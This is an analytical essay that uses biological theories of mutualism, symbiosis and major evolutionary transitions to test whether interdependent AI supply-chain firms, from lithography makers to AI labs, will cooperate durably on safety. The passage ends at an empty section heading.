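# Complementary specialization in the AI supply chain: mutual dependence, integration and cooperation on safety

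## Mergers of unlike organisms and the firms that build AI

In complementary specialization, partners do different kinds of work, and each partner's work is worth more when the other's is available. This is common among both species and companies. The AI supply chain is a clear example. One company builds the machines that print microchips, another runs the factories, another designs the chips, and others rent out the finished computers. Companies called AI labs then use those computers to train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Each of these stages is a layer of the supply chain.

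A few times in the history of life, different organisms that depended on each other have merged into a single organism. One could argue from this that AI firms that depend on each other as heavily will come to share interests, and so will cooperate lastingly on keeping AI safe. The steps of this argument are easy to confuse, and separating them requires some biology, then a description of what each firm does.

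### The mitochondrion and two kinds of merger

Nearly every cell in a plant, an animal or a fungus contains mitochondria, small bodies that turn food and oxygen into energy the cell can use. They descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe more than a billion years ago. They still carry a little DNA and still divide, but only inside a cell, which passes them on to its offspring. Almost all of the host's descendants came to depend on mitochondria.

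Biologists call such an event a major transition. After it, units that once reproduced alone reproduce only as parts of a larger individual, with little conflict inside it. The idea comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who proposed in the 1990s that a few such transitions produced most of life's complexity. For example, genes joined into genomes and cells into animals.

In the lecture *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, which draws on his 1997 article, the evolutionary biologist David Queller sorts major transitions into two kinds. A fraternal transition joins similar, related units, such as the cells of a body. An egalitarian transition joins unlike, unrelated partners, such as the bacterium and its host. The table below follows his and adds a last row, the greatest hurdle, from the fuller version in his published work.

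| | Fraternal transition | Egalitarian transition |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and mitochondria in a cell, genes in a chromosome |
| Kind of units | Like, exchangeable | Unlike, not exchangeable |
| Reproductive rights | Some units reproduce and the rest help them | All partners keep reproducing |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
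| Control of conflicts | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
| Greatest hurdle | Finding an initial advantage | Controlling conflicts |

The kind of units matters because it determines which units can replace each other. A skin cell and a liver cell carry the same genes, and either could have developed into the other type, whereas a mitochondrion and a nucleus are not interchangeable in this way.

Reproduction differs just as sharply. Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation, while the nucleus and mitochondria of a dividing cell both pass copies to the daughter cells. "Egalitarian" here means only that both partners reproduce, not that they have equal power or take equal shares.

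Identical cells that clump together at first gain only the benefits of size, such as being harder to eat. Partners of different kinds can offer each other more from the start. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, a theoretical paper on how biological organisation evolves, egalitarian transitions start mainly because the partners supply complementary functions, each of which is worth more when the other is present. Members of different species can also be specialists before they ever meet, whereas members of one species generally have to form a group before dividing the labour (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*).

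Conflict is harder to control between unlike partners than between relatives. A worker bee that helps her mother breed passes on many of her own genes through her sisters, so kinship prevents much of the conflict between them. A bacterium and its host lack this shared genetic interest, and Queller's table lists mutual dependence as what limits conflict between them, because a partner that ruins the other also ruins itself. The whole argument about AI firms is based on this entry.

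Relatives find it fairly easy to avoid exploiting one another, so their greatest hurdle is finding a reason to group at all. Unlike partners have that reason from the start, and their greatest hurdle is therefore preventing one side from living at the other's expense. If the comparison holds for companies, showing that chip designers and chip factories do different things and profit from each other's work doesn't show that they can avoid exploiting each other, which is the harder problem.

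Biologists disagree about how much conflict matters in the major transitions. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that each transition could proceed stably only because something limited conflict within the new individual, partly in reply to biologists who give conflict a minor role. According to *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, however, that scepticism mainly concerns fraternal transitions, where close kinship may leave little conflict to resolve. The scepticism gives no reason to think conflict is a smaller obstacle when unrelated organisms merge.

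### Two conditions for a new individual

West and colleagues set two conditions for a partnership to count as a single organism. The partners must be mutually dependent, meaning that units that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger whole. Conflict between the parts must also be negligible, so that biologists can treat the whole as one agent with one purpose. Biologists call dependence obligate when a partner cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and facultative when it benefits from the other but could manage alone.

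Neither condition is enough by itself. West and colleagues classify colonies of *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, as mutually dependent, yet between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony can use. Queller attributes this to how the larvae are fed. Honeybee workers control who becomes a queen by feeding some larvae differently, but *Melipona* workers feed all larvae alike, so the larvae determine their own caste. In one species, *Melipona beecheii*, 15.8 per cent of females develop into queens, and workers behead nearly all of them within a day. Social aphid colonies have negligible conflict, but their breeders can still reproduce if someone removes the soldiers, so mutual dependence does not hold the group together.

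Both of these cases come from within one species, whereas AI firms are supposed to resemble partners from different species. West and colleagues cite the bacterium *Hamiltonella defensa* in black bean aphids as an example of unlike partners with little conflict and no dependence. Their list of failed transitions includes no unlike pair that is mutually dependent but still in conflict. That is what one would expect if dependence removed conflict between unlike partners, so it gives Queller's entry some support. The support is limited because the list is a short set of illustrations, and West and colleagues say that biology lacks a formal theory of what removes conflict between species.

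They also mention a fact about plants that seems to me the most useful one in this literature for thinking about firms.

Genes outside the nucleus, such as those in mitochondria, can benefit from making a plant male-sterile. In most plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation in seeds and almost never in pollen, so resources that go into pollen do almost nothing to spread mitochondrial genes. Mitochondria and their host cells merged long ago and depend on each other completely, but they still conflict over pollen, the one matter on which their interests differ.

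Dependence can be reversed, as it was in some human parasites that lost their mitochondria. It is also always relative to a group that the observer chooses. West and colleagues point out that a lion's cells depend on one another, but the lion also depends on zebras, and the zebras on grass. The same choice arises with companies, since every AI firm needs electricity, but that does not mean it is merging with its electricity supplier.

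### From a lithography machine to an AI lab

The easiest way to see where each firm fits in the supply chain is to follow one AI accelerator, a chip that does the calculations for training and running a model.

It starts with a machine from the Dutch company ASML. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, explains the process in plain terms. A chip factory coats a disc of silicon, the wafer, with a light-sensitive layer. The lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, and gases then etch away the surplus material. The factory repeats this for layer after layer, through hundreds of steps that can take up to six months. How fine the pattern can be depends on a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

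CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest structure the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k1 covers refinements of the optics and the process. Shorter wavelengths print smaller structures. The most intricate layers of the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it.

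TSMC, in Taiwan, runs the factory. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips for others who design them. ASML's machine is one of many on its production line, which also uses deposition, etching and inspection equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, calls these equipment makers complementary rather than interchangeable, because a factory missing one essential class of machine cannot use the rest. This is a very strict form of complementarity, though he describes only the equipment makers this way, not the whole supply chain.

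The American company Nvidia designs the accelerator and supplies the pattern that TSMC prints. Nvidia's engineers design the circuits with specialised software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. The company also provides CUDA, the platform developers use to program its chips.

A processor is of little use if data reach it too slowly, so a memory maker such as SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A packaging process, such as TSMC's, joins the processor and memory into one component. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) then build these components into servers.

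A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, buys the servers, houses and connects them in a data centre, and rents out the computing power. An AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rents that computing power to train a model and then run it to answer customers' requests. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) describes how makers of AI models build and run them on Nvidia's hardware and software in the cloud providers' data centres.

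Accounts differ on how many layers the AI supply chain has. NVIDIA counts five (energy, chips and systems, infrastructure, models, and applications), which puts lithography, manufacturing and chip design in a single layer. A finer division suits this section better because its argument rests on how the firms in those three fields depend on one another.

The AI supply chain is more like a network. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links. It is densest around the large model developers, where the search began, and it omits private deals. In this network, organisations often play several roles at once, and some links form loops. Google designs chips, rents out computing power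 and trains models. ASML, at the opposite end of the supply chain from the labs, has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI lab Mistral for a stake of about 11 per cent, and it plans to explore using Mistral's models in its own products and research.

### The argument in numbered form

With the firms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The firms have complementary functions.
2. They cannot do without one another.
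3. Their fortunes are therefore tied: each gains or loses when the others do.
4. Tied fortunes restrain conflict and favour integration, the joining of decisions that partners used to take separately, whether by long contract, shared ownership or merger.
5. Safety is among the interests that the firms share.

Therefore the firms will cooperate durably on safety.

Safety cooperation here means an action that firms agree on, that requires at least one of them to give something up, and that lowers the risk their AI systems pose to others. This excludes joint statements that require no firm to give anything up and measures that protect only the firms' own property.

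Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print, so each premise should be attributed only to those who hold it. Premises 1 and 2 have support in the supply-chain literature. Cen and colleagues write that specialization makes the industry more efficient and also creates interdependence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats lithography, chip manufacture, memory, chip design and cloud computing as stages that cannot replace one another, and adds that no actor is fully autonomous. Both that paper and Marciniak use the term "asymmetric interdependence". The asymmetry matters because premise 2 is easier to defend for some pairs of firms than for others.

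None of these works predicts cooperation on safety. Cen and colleagues conclude from the same facts that dependence gives some firms power over others, spreads shocks, and fragments responsibility when many organisations build a system together. If it is unclear who is responsible for a harm, each firm has less reason to pay to prevent it, which counts against premise 5.

Some biologists defend premises 3 and 4 for organisms. West and colleagues describe how partners gain by helping each other when their reproductive success is linked, and Queller lists mutual dependence as the control on conflict between unlike partners. I see no biological counterpart to premise 5 in any of this work.

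A major evolutionary transition leads the parts of the new individual to cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee any benefit to outsiders. A lion's cells, for example, cooperate almost perfectly without making zebras any safer.

The comparison between merged organisms and AI firms is an analogy, so it can suggest which conditions to check but cannot show that companies meet them. Some differences strengthen the argument. Natural selection favours an arrangement that reduces conflict only if it brings an immediate benefit, as West and colleagues point out, whereas a board of directors can accept a cost this year to have less conflict with a partner in ten years. Other differences weaken it. Companies do not reproduce, so "cannot reproduce without the other" has to become something like "cannot stay in business without the other". A mitochondrion also has one host cell, while TSMC makes chips for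 both Nvidia and its competitors.

The inferences between the premises also need checking. Complementary functions do not guarantee dependence. Legumes get nitrogen from rhizobia, bacteria that live in their roots, but can grow and reproduce without them. Dependence, in turn, need not mean that both parties do well or badly together. A small hospital cannot work without its electricity supplier, but the supplier would lose very little if the hospital closed. And in the male-sterile plants, a conflict persists even though the parties' fortunes are closely tied.

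Finally, the argument applies to less of the industry than its conclusion suggests. Firms in different layers are unlike and can't easily replace each other, which fits Queller's egalitarian category. Rival AI labs are alike, and many customers could switch between them, so they would fit the fraternal category, except that they lack the kinship that limits conflict there. A lab's mutual dependence with its chip supplier doesn't give it a reason to make a costly safety agreement with a competitor.

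## When partners with different functions gain by joining

Premise 1 is that the firms have complementary functions, meaning that doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other. This is stricter than the everyday sense of two things that go well together, which is too vague to test. A mill and a bakery meet the stricter definition because extra flour is worth little to a town with one small oven, but worth more if the town adds a second.

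To put this exactly, let x and y be the levels of the two functions, and let V be the value the partners get from them together. The functions are complementary if

V(high x, high y) − V(low x, high y) > V(high x, low y) − V(low x, low y)

The left side is the gain from raising x when y is high, and the right side is the same gain when y is low. If x and y vary smoothly, the condition is that the cross-derivative ∂²V/∂x∂y is positive. If it is negative, the functions are substitutes, and more of one reduces the gain from adding more of the other.

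Different functions alone don't ensure that partners gain by joining. A better shoe repairer doesn't make a bakery's oven more valuable, so the joint value V of the two businesses is the sum of two separate amounts, and its cross-derivative is zero.

Economies of scale are harder to tell apart from complementarity. Ten cells may be harder to eat in a clump than apart, so each gains from the others' presence, and the inequality can hold for two halves of the clump even though all the cells do the same job. A simple test is to replace one partner with a copy of the other. Replacing a cell with a copy of its neighbour does the clump no harm, but a town that replaces its bakery with a second mill is left without bread.

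Whether two functions are complementary can also depend on the environment. Fewell and Bronstein, in *Mutualism and division of labour*, describe snapping shrimp that live inside sea sponges and defend them in return for shelter. The shrimp clearly gain, but the sponge's gain depends on how many predators are nearby, so the relationship ranges from benefiting both species to benefiting only the shrimp.

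### Why specialists can do better

Complementarity is a reason to have both functions, but not by itself a reason to divide them between two partners, because one organism or firm could do both.

One reason to divide tasks between partners is accelerating returns. West and colleagues consider an organism splitting a fixed amount of effort between two tasks. If doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result, natural selection tends to favour specialists. Suppose the result is the square of the effort. Two generalists that each put half their effort into each task together produce half a unit per task, while two specialists produce a whole unit per task. If the result is instead the square root of the effort, returns diminish and the generalists produce more, about 1.41 units per task against the specialists' 1.

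Returns can accelerate because a task takes a lot of effort before it yields anything. In the volvocine algae, for example, a cell has to grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce. Returns can also accelerate because two tasks interfere with each other. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that cyanobacteria use to fix nitrogen, and in some species different cells do the two jobs.

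Biologists long treated accelerating returns as a requirement for division of labour. Cooper, Frost and colleagues, in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, show that there are two other routes. They start with a group whose members all help one another equally, then let some members (the helpers) help slightly more and the others (the breeders) help slightly less and reproduce more. With h for the helpers' level of help and r for the breeders', the change in the group's fitness is approximately

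ΔW ≈ aΔh + bΔr + ½cΔh² + ½dΔr² + eΔhΔr

The coefficients a and b measure the effect of a small change by one side alone, which matters when the members already differed in what they do well. The coefficients c and d reflect accelerating returns. The coefficient e measures how a change on one side affects the return to a change on the other, so it corresponds to the cross-derivative in the definition above, with the sign reversed because the breeders specialize by lowering r. Any one of these three effects can make specialization beneficial, even if the other two contribute nothing.

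Cooper and colleagues expect existing differences between partners to be a widespread cause of division of labour between species. Such differences can start it whether returns accelerate or diminish.

### A worked exchange

To see how much two unlike partners can gain from such differences, suppose each needs equal amounts of two resources, A and B, and grows only as fast as the scarcer one allows. In a day, partner 1 can make 6 units of A or 2 of B, and partner 2 can make 2 of A or 6 of B. Each can also split its day between the two resources, making proportionally less of each.

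Alone, partner 1 has to spend three quarters of its day making B, which it is bad at, and ends up with 1.5 units each of A and B. Partner 2 has to spend as much of its day on A, which it is bad at, and ends up with the same amounts. If each makes only what it is good at, together they have 6 units of A and 6 of B. They can then swap 3 units of A for 3 of B, which leaves each with 3 of both, so both grow twice as fast without working any longer.

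The table changes the example in three ways. Each figure is a partner's growth, with partner 1 first.

| Version of the example | Growth alone | Growth with trade |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 |
| Partner 2 is a copy of partner 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| A and B can replace each other as food | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Partner 1 makes 6 A or 6 B, partner 2 makes 1 A or 3 B | 3 and 0.75 | 3.5 and 1 |

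With constant returns, partners gain from trading A and B only if they differ in what they do well and each needs both products. Identical partners gain nothing because they give up the same amount of A for each extra unit of B. Different partners gain nothing if A and B can replace each other, because each can rely on the one it makes best. With accelerating returns, even identical partners could gain, as the two specialists above did.

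In the last row, partner 1 is better at making both resources, yet it still gains by trading, here at a rate of 2 B for 1 A. It gains because it gives up one unit of A for every B it makes, while partner 2 gives up only a third of a unit. Economists say that partner 2 has a comparative advantage in B.

The idea of comparative advantage comes from the economist David Ricardo, who illustrated it with trade in wine and cloth between Portugal and England. In *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë (2016) credit the ecologists Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema with first applying it to biological markets. Schwartz and Hoeksema modelled the common partnership between plants and fungi, in which trees and fungi swap sugar for fertiliser (Science News, 1998). In their theory, a species that is even slightly better at acquiring one resource than at acquiring another will often do better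 to specialise in the first and trade for the second.

Tasoff, Mee and Wang (2015), in *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade*, derive a stricter result for microbes that exchange the substances they need for growth. In their model, as in the example, a cell can't use one substance in place of another. They prove mathematically that, in this model, both species can gain only if they differ in how well they produce one substance relative to the other. Their experiment with *Escherichia coli* bacteria supported a different prediction, that a trading species faces a trade-off between growing faster and making up a larger share of the population.

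Partners can also differ in what they need. According to *Expanding comparative-advantage biological market models*, the benefit of exchange depends on the partners' relative abilities and requirements, and on the shape of the trade-off between acquiring one resource and acquiring the other. Partners with different requirements can sometimes gain from exchange by becoming less specialised than they were alone. Suppose two partners have the same abilities, and each can make any amounts of A and B whose squares add up to 10. One needs three times as much A as B, and the other needs the reverse. Alone, each makes 3 units of the resource it needs more and 1 of the other. If both instead make about 2.24 units of each and trade, both grow about 12 per cent faster.

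These calculations don't determine how the partners share the gain. In the original example, both are better off at any exchange rate between one third and three units of A per unit of B. At two units of A for one of B, partner 1 grows by 2 and partner 2 by 4. The total is still 6, but the partners could easily disagree over how to divide it.

### Complementary partners that never merged

Fraternal transitions, in which members of one species join together, can begin without complementary functions. Cells clump together to escape predators, to make better use of substances they release, or to form fruiting bodies that help them disperse. Social insects group to defend a valuable resource, or to raise young that need care for longer than a parent may live. The division of labour comes later, so, as West and colleagues point out, the usefulness of having different types of cell may not explain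 why the first multicellular groups appeared.

In egalitarian transitions, complementary functions seem to be present from the beginning, but many partners that have them never merge. Legumes and their rhizobia, for example, remain separate organisms even though their functions are highly complementary by the definition above. The bacteria take nitrogen from the air for the plant and receive carbohydrates, proteins and oxygen in return.

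West and colleagues nevertheless say that legumes and their rhizobia have not made a major transition. The plant can live without the bacteria, and the two conflict enough for selection to favour cheats, bacteria that take the plant's resources and give little back. Legumes respond by cutting off supplies. Hammerstein and Noë describe experiments with soya beans in which the rhizobia were in an atmosphere without nitrogen and so could not deliver any. The plants tended to stop sending resources to the roots concerned.

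The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses and feeds luminous bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, in a light organ on its underside. The bacteria's glow hides the squid's silhouette from anything below it.

A young squid hatches without these bacteria and has to take them in from the sea. It defends the entrances to its light organ with antibacterial substances that *V. fischeri* seems to resist better than other bacteria do. Once a population has built up, the squid lets no more in, and every day it pushes out 90 to 95 per cent of the bacteria. It also gets rid of bacteria that don't produce light, though biologists don't fully understand how.

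In both partnerships, the host rewards useful partners and starves or expels useless ones, which biologists call sanctions. Sanctions are enough to keep the exchange going, but West and colleagues doubt that they can suppress competition among the bacteria enough for a major transition.

Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria also exchange nutrients, but West and colleagues count them as having made the transition. The aphids can't survive without *Buchnera*, and the bacteria pass from mother to young, so they spread mainly by helping their host reproduce. Complementary functions therefore aren't what separates this pair from the legumes and the squid.

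To exchange such functions, companies have even less need to merge. As Hammerstein and Noë point out, no other species has institutions as powerful as human laws, which could in principle protect almost any trade against breach of contract. A chip designer can sue a partner that breaks a contract, while a squid has to check whether its bacteria are producing light. Contracts between firms are often incomplete, which limits this advantage, but legal protection still makes lasting trade between separate firms more likely than biology alone would suggest.

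### Which AI firms are complementary

A broad layer of the AI supply chain can hold very different firms, so working in different layers is not a reliable test of whether two firms are complementary. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), puts ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix together in a computing-power layer, yet none of them could do another's job. It is better to apply the definition directly, with the copy check as a guide.

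A chip designer and a foundry clearly gain by joining, because each needs what the other provides. Nvidia can't sell a design as a chip until a foundry manufactures it, and TSMC's production lines have nothing to make without designs. A better design makes each wafer more valuable, and more wafers increase what Nvidia can earn from the design. The gain depends on the two firms having different functions, since two chip designers without a foundry could not produce any chips.

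Accelerating returns help explain why some firms design chips and others make them. Chip factories need a very large investment before they produce anything, so a foundry that fills its lines with orders from many designers can make each chip more cheaply than a designer with a half-empty factory. But according to Frost and colleagues, costs can also fall when one firm works in several layers of the supply chain and benefits from the complementarities between them. Complementary functions can therefore be split between two specialised partners or combined in one large firm.

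Rival AI labs are close substitutes, so they don't meet the condition of having different functions. Frost and colleagues place OpenAI and Anthropic together at the frontier of model development, with limited outside business in computing power and cloud services. If a copy of one replaced the other, customers would lose some choice but could still get a frontier model. A company that already uses one lab's model for its programmers gains much less from adding the other's than it did from the first. When one lab improves its model, it tends to take customers from the other.

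Rival AI labs aren't perfect substitutes. Some customers use two models for different tasks, or keep one in reserve, and each lab can learn from research the other publishes. Rivals can also help each other unintentionally, because their combined orders help pay for new chip factories. The benefits from published research and new factories come from having more firms do the same kind of work, so they resemble the advantages of a clump of cells more than those of a plant and its bacteria.

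It's safer to classify functions than whole firms, because one firm can work in several layers of the supply chain. Google, for example, complements AI labs by renting them chips, but it also competes with them by trying to sell their customers a better model.

| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC | Complementary | The most advanced chips need both the machine and the factory |
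| TSMC and Nvidia | Complementary | A chip needs both a design and a manufacturer |
| SK Hynix and Nvidia | Complementary | The processor needs fast memory beside it |
| Cloud provider and AI lab | Complementary | Training a model takes both computing power and the skill to use it |
| Nvidia and AMD | Mainly substitutes | Both design accelerators |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Mainly substitutes | Both sell access to frontier models |
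| Google and a lab that rents its chips | Both | Google supplies the lab and competes with it |

Most of the complementary pairs in the table also resemble partnerships between species in how different the partners are. Fewell and Bronstein observe that species in a mutualism are nearly always distantly related and feed at different levels of the food chain, probably because an organism rarely needs a partner for something its own kind can provide. Similarly, a lab has little reason to buy from a rival what it already makes itself.

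Premise 1 therefore holds for firms that supply one another, and for part of what Google does. It doesn't cover rival labs, which are discussed most often in debates about AI safety, where a common worry is that competition will push each lab to release models before testing them properly. If rival labs cooperate on safety, it must be for some reason other than complementary functions. One possible reason is economies of scale, since a good safety test takes about as much work to devise for one lab as for five.

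## How biological partners become unable to live apart

Legumes and rhizobia do better together but can live apart, while aphids and *Buchnera* cannot. Both pairs have complementary functions, so showing that the firms' functions are complementary (premise 1) does not establish that the firms cannot do without one another (premise 2).

Biologists call a close, lasting association between different species a symbiosis, and usually call the larger partner the host and the smaller one the symbiont. Nguyen and van Baalen (2020), in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, count a symbiosis as obligate if at least one partner cannot complete its life cycle alone. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, uses a stricter definition for symbionts that live inside their hosts, under which both partners must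 die if they lose each other. The definitions disagree about one-sided cases such as the tapeworm, which has no digestive tract and absorbs food from its host's gut, while the host would be better off without it. It is therefore clearer to ask separately whether each partner can live without the other.

### Removing a partner

To test for dependence, biologists remove one partner and measure how well the other survives and reproduces, which together make up its fitness. If W is a partner's fitness in the association and W₀ is its fitness alone, its dependence can be written as

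D = (W − W₀) / W

If D is 0, the partner loses nothing when separated. If D is 1, it can't survive or reproduce alone, so its dependence is obligate. Values in between are degrees of facultative dependence.

Whether partners appear able to live apart can depend on the conditions of the experiment. Nguyen and van Baalen note that many partners that seem inseparable in nature can grow alone in a laboratory, presumably because the laboratory supplies what the other partner used to provide. A laboratory can also hide dependence by removing threats, so a symbiont that protects its host against parasites will look useless in a dish without parasites.

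### Dependence without benefit

A partner can have a high D without having gained from the association. In the worked exchange in the previous section, each partner grew by 1.5 alone and by 3 with trade, so D was 50 per cent. Suppose partner 1 now loses the ability to make resource B. It still grows by 3 with trade but can't grow without it, so D rises to 100 per cent. Its gain over its independent ancestor is still 1.5. If the exchange rate then worsens until partner 1 grows by only 1.2, it is worse off than its ancestor but still can't leave.

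The removal test misses this because it compares a partner with the same partner separated today, not with its free-living ancestor, which is usually no longer available to measure.

*Endosymbiosis* (Keeling and McCutcheon, 2017) questions the common assumption that nutritional symbioses, and even structures such as mitochondria, benefit both sides. A 2022 book chapter with the same main title adds that the costs and benefits of mitochondria and plastids (the cyanobacteria-derived structures in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis) can be uncertain and depend on the point of reference. A mitochondrion certainly does better inside a cell than outside, where it would die, but it is much harder to say whether it does better than the free bacterium it came from.

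In living species too, a partnership can be necessary without benefiting both partners. *Euplotes*, a single-celled freshwater organism, often has a bacterium called *Polynucleobacter* living inside it. According to the University of British Columbia's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), the host needs the bacterium to survive, but the bacterium gains no advantage. The hosts also keep replacing their bacteria with fresh ones from the water, so *Euplotes* depends on having some such bacterium but not on any particular one.

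A host can also come to need a symbiont that never gave it anything it lacked. Sullivan describes symbionts that create this need by taking over a basic process in the host or becoming built into it. He calls these relationships addictive.

### How the ability to live alone disappears

Partners can become dependent on each other through extreme division of labour. A partner that does a task less often can resume it, but once it stops altogether, natural selection no longer preserves the genes for it, and mutations can destroy them. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, define interdependence as a sharing of essential functions and regard the loss of the ability to exist alone as its hallmark. For example, cicadas and the bacteria that supply their nutrients cannot survive without each other.

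A species can also become dependent on neighbours that it has no exchange with. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) developed this idea to explain a puzzle about *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the sea. Within a few hours, sunlight produces enough hydrogen peroxide in sterile seawater to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. Most of its close relatives carry a gene for an enzyme that destroys peroxide, but no *Prochlorococcus* genome sequenced by then contained it.

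*Prochlorococcus* survives because other microbes destroy the hydrogen peroxide around it. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water, so a cell that clears it from its interior also lowers the level outside. Morris and colleagues call such a function leaky, because neighbours inevitably share the benefit. The Black Queen hypothesis takes its name from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid the queen of spades, although one of them has to take it.

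Losing a gene for a leaky function pays if the saving is larger than the cost. The saving is

B = (Q_A − Q_M) / Q_A

where Q_A is the amount of some scarce resource that a cell needs with the gene and Q_M is the amount it needs without it. For a mutant that would die without any protection, the simplest version of the cost is

C = (k_M − k) / k_M

where k_M is the protection a cell needs to grow at full speed and k is the protection it actually gets, including from its neighbours. The loss spreads when B is greater than C.

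The peroxide enzyme contains a lot of iron, and Morris and colleagues estimate that *Prochlorococcus* needs about 0.2 per cent less iron without it. By this formula, losing the gene benefits the mutant only if it still gets more than 99.8 per cent of the protection it needs. Where neighbours provide that much, even this small saving can matter. Morris and colleagues calculate that the mutant could make up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years.

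The process limits itself because peroxide builds up as cells with the gene become rarer, which raises C until it equals B. Until then, each gene loss makes the next one more beneficial. If a cell needs 100 units of iron and drops a gene that uses 10, it saves 10 per cent. Dropping another gene that uses 10 then saves about 11 per cent of the remaining 90.

A biological function is leaky when it also benefits neighbouring species. Species that are quick to lose such a function gain an advantage, and the last to retain it carries the burden for the whole community. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes this process and discusses how such dependencies could have preceded the mitochondrion. The dependence is one-sided if only one function is leaky, but if two are, each species can lose a different one and come to depend on the other.

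None of this requires cooperation. The microbes that destroy peroxide do so to protect themselves, and *Prochlorococcus* gives them nothing in return. The arrangement needn't harm them, since many probably live on carbon that *Prochlorococcus* fixes. *Prochlorococcus* also doesn't rely on a single partner species. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that competing photosynthetic microbes protect it, in addition to the bacteria that Morris and colleagues had in mind.

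Neighbours often leak too little for this to happen. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* reports microscope observations of single *E. coli* cells that could not make certain amino acids. These mutants grew poorly among normal cells, and even worse in clusters, where they depleted the small supply. They grew faster than normal cells only when the researchers added amino acids or, in a mathematical model, when leakage passed a threshold.

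Genes can also disappear when losing them brings no advantage. If only a few bacteria pass from a mother insect to each egg, chance largely determines which ones start the next population. A bacterium with a damaged gene may be passed on while its healthier relatives are not. Biologists call this random change genetic drift, and it is stronger when the founding group is smaller.

Morris and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments that show the difference. In one, researchers restarted *Salmonella* populations from a single cell every day, and the bacteria lost large amounts of DNA, which often harmed them. In the other, researchers restarted *E. coli* populations each day from about five million cells. All 12 populations lost the same stretch of DNA, which gave them an advantage of about 1 per cent.

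Bacteria confined to a host rarely meet other bacteria that could supply replacements for lost genes, so genetic drift can leave a symbiont unable to live alone even if independence would have served it better.

### Which hosts are most dependent

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, compared 106 symbioses between 89 host species and 58 kinds of bacteria. For each, they used published experiments that removed the bacteria and measured the host's size, survival, number of offspring or a similar trait. They defined the host's dependence, which corresponds to D above, as the percentage fall in its fitness after the bacteria were removed.

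The researchers looked at what the symbiont does for the host and how it reaches new hosts. Symbionts can pass from a host to its own offspring (vertical transmission) or move between unrelated hosts, often through the environment (horizontal transmission).

| Symbionts removed | Average fall in host fitness |
|---|---|
| Vertically transmitted | 52% |
| Horizontally transmitted | 21% |
| Nutritional | 43% |
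| Defensive | 28% |
| Nutritional and vertically transmitted | 61% |
| Nutritional and horizontally transmitted | 19% |

Hosts depend more on symbionts that provide nutrients than on those that provide protection, possibly because they need nutrients in every generation but protection only when enemies are present. Vertical transmission, in which hosts pass symbionts to their offspring, ties a symbiont's reproduction to its host's and keeps the two lineages together long enough to adapt to each other.

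There are clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* takes up its bacteria from the sea each generation but can't live without them. Aphids reliably pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella insecticola* to their young, yet removing it causes them no appreciable harm.

The averages are also less certain than they look. Related species tend to resemble one another, so Fisher and colleagues used statistical models that allow for shared ancestry. In one of these models, hosts lost about 37 percentage points more fitness when the symbiont was vertically transmitted. The 95 per cent interval ran from 68 points more to 8 points less, although their equivalent of a p-value was 0.01. The interval excluded zero in an analysis that used only measures of fecundity and allowed for the hosts' ancestry.

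Fisher and colleagues also report that hosts depend more on vertically transmitted symbionts with smaller genomes, but the evidence for this is weak. After they accounted for shared ancestry, one estimate was slightly positive and the other slightly negative, with wide intervals around both. There is much stronger evidence that vertically transmitted symbionts have smaller genomes than horizontally transmitted ones.

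Even a strong correlation between vertical transmission and host dependence wouldn't show what caused the dependence. Vertical transmission may make hosts more dependent, but a host that already needs its bacteria has more to gain from passing them on reliably. Defensive symbionts may seem less important than they are because experimenters can't easily reproduce natural levels of attack. Fisher and colleagues included only bacteria with some reported benefit to the host, so their data can't show how often hosts become dependent on symbionts that never helped them.

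### One partnership, several kinds of dependence

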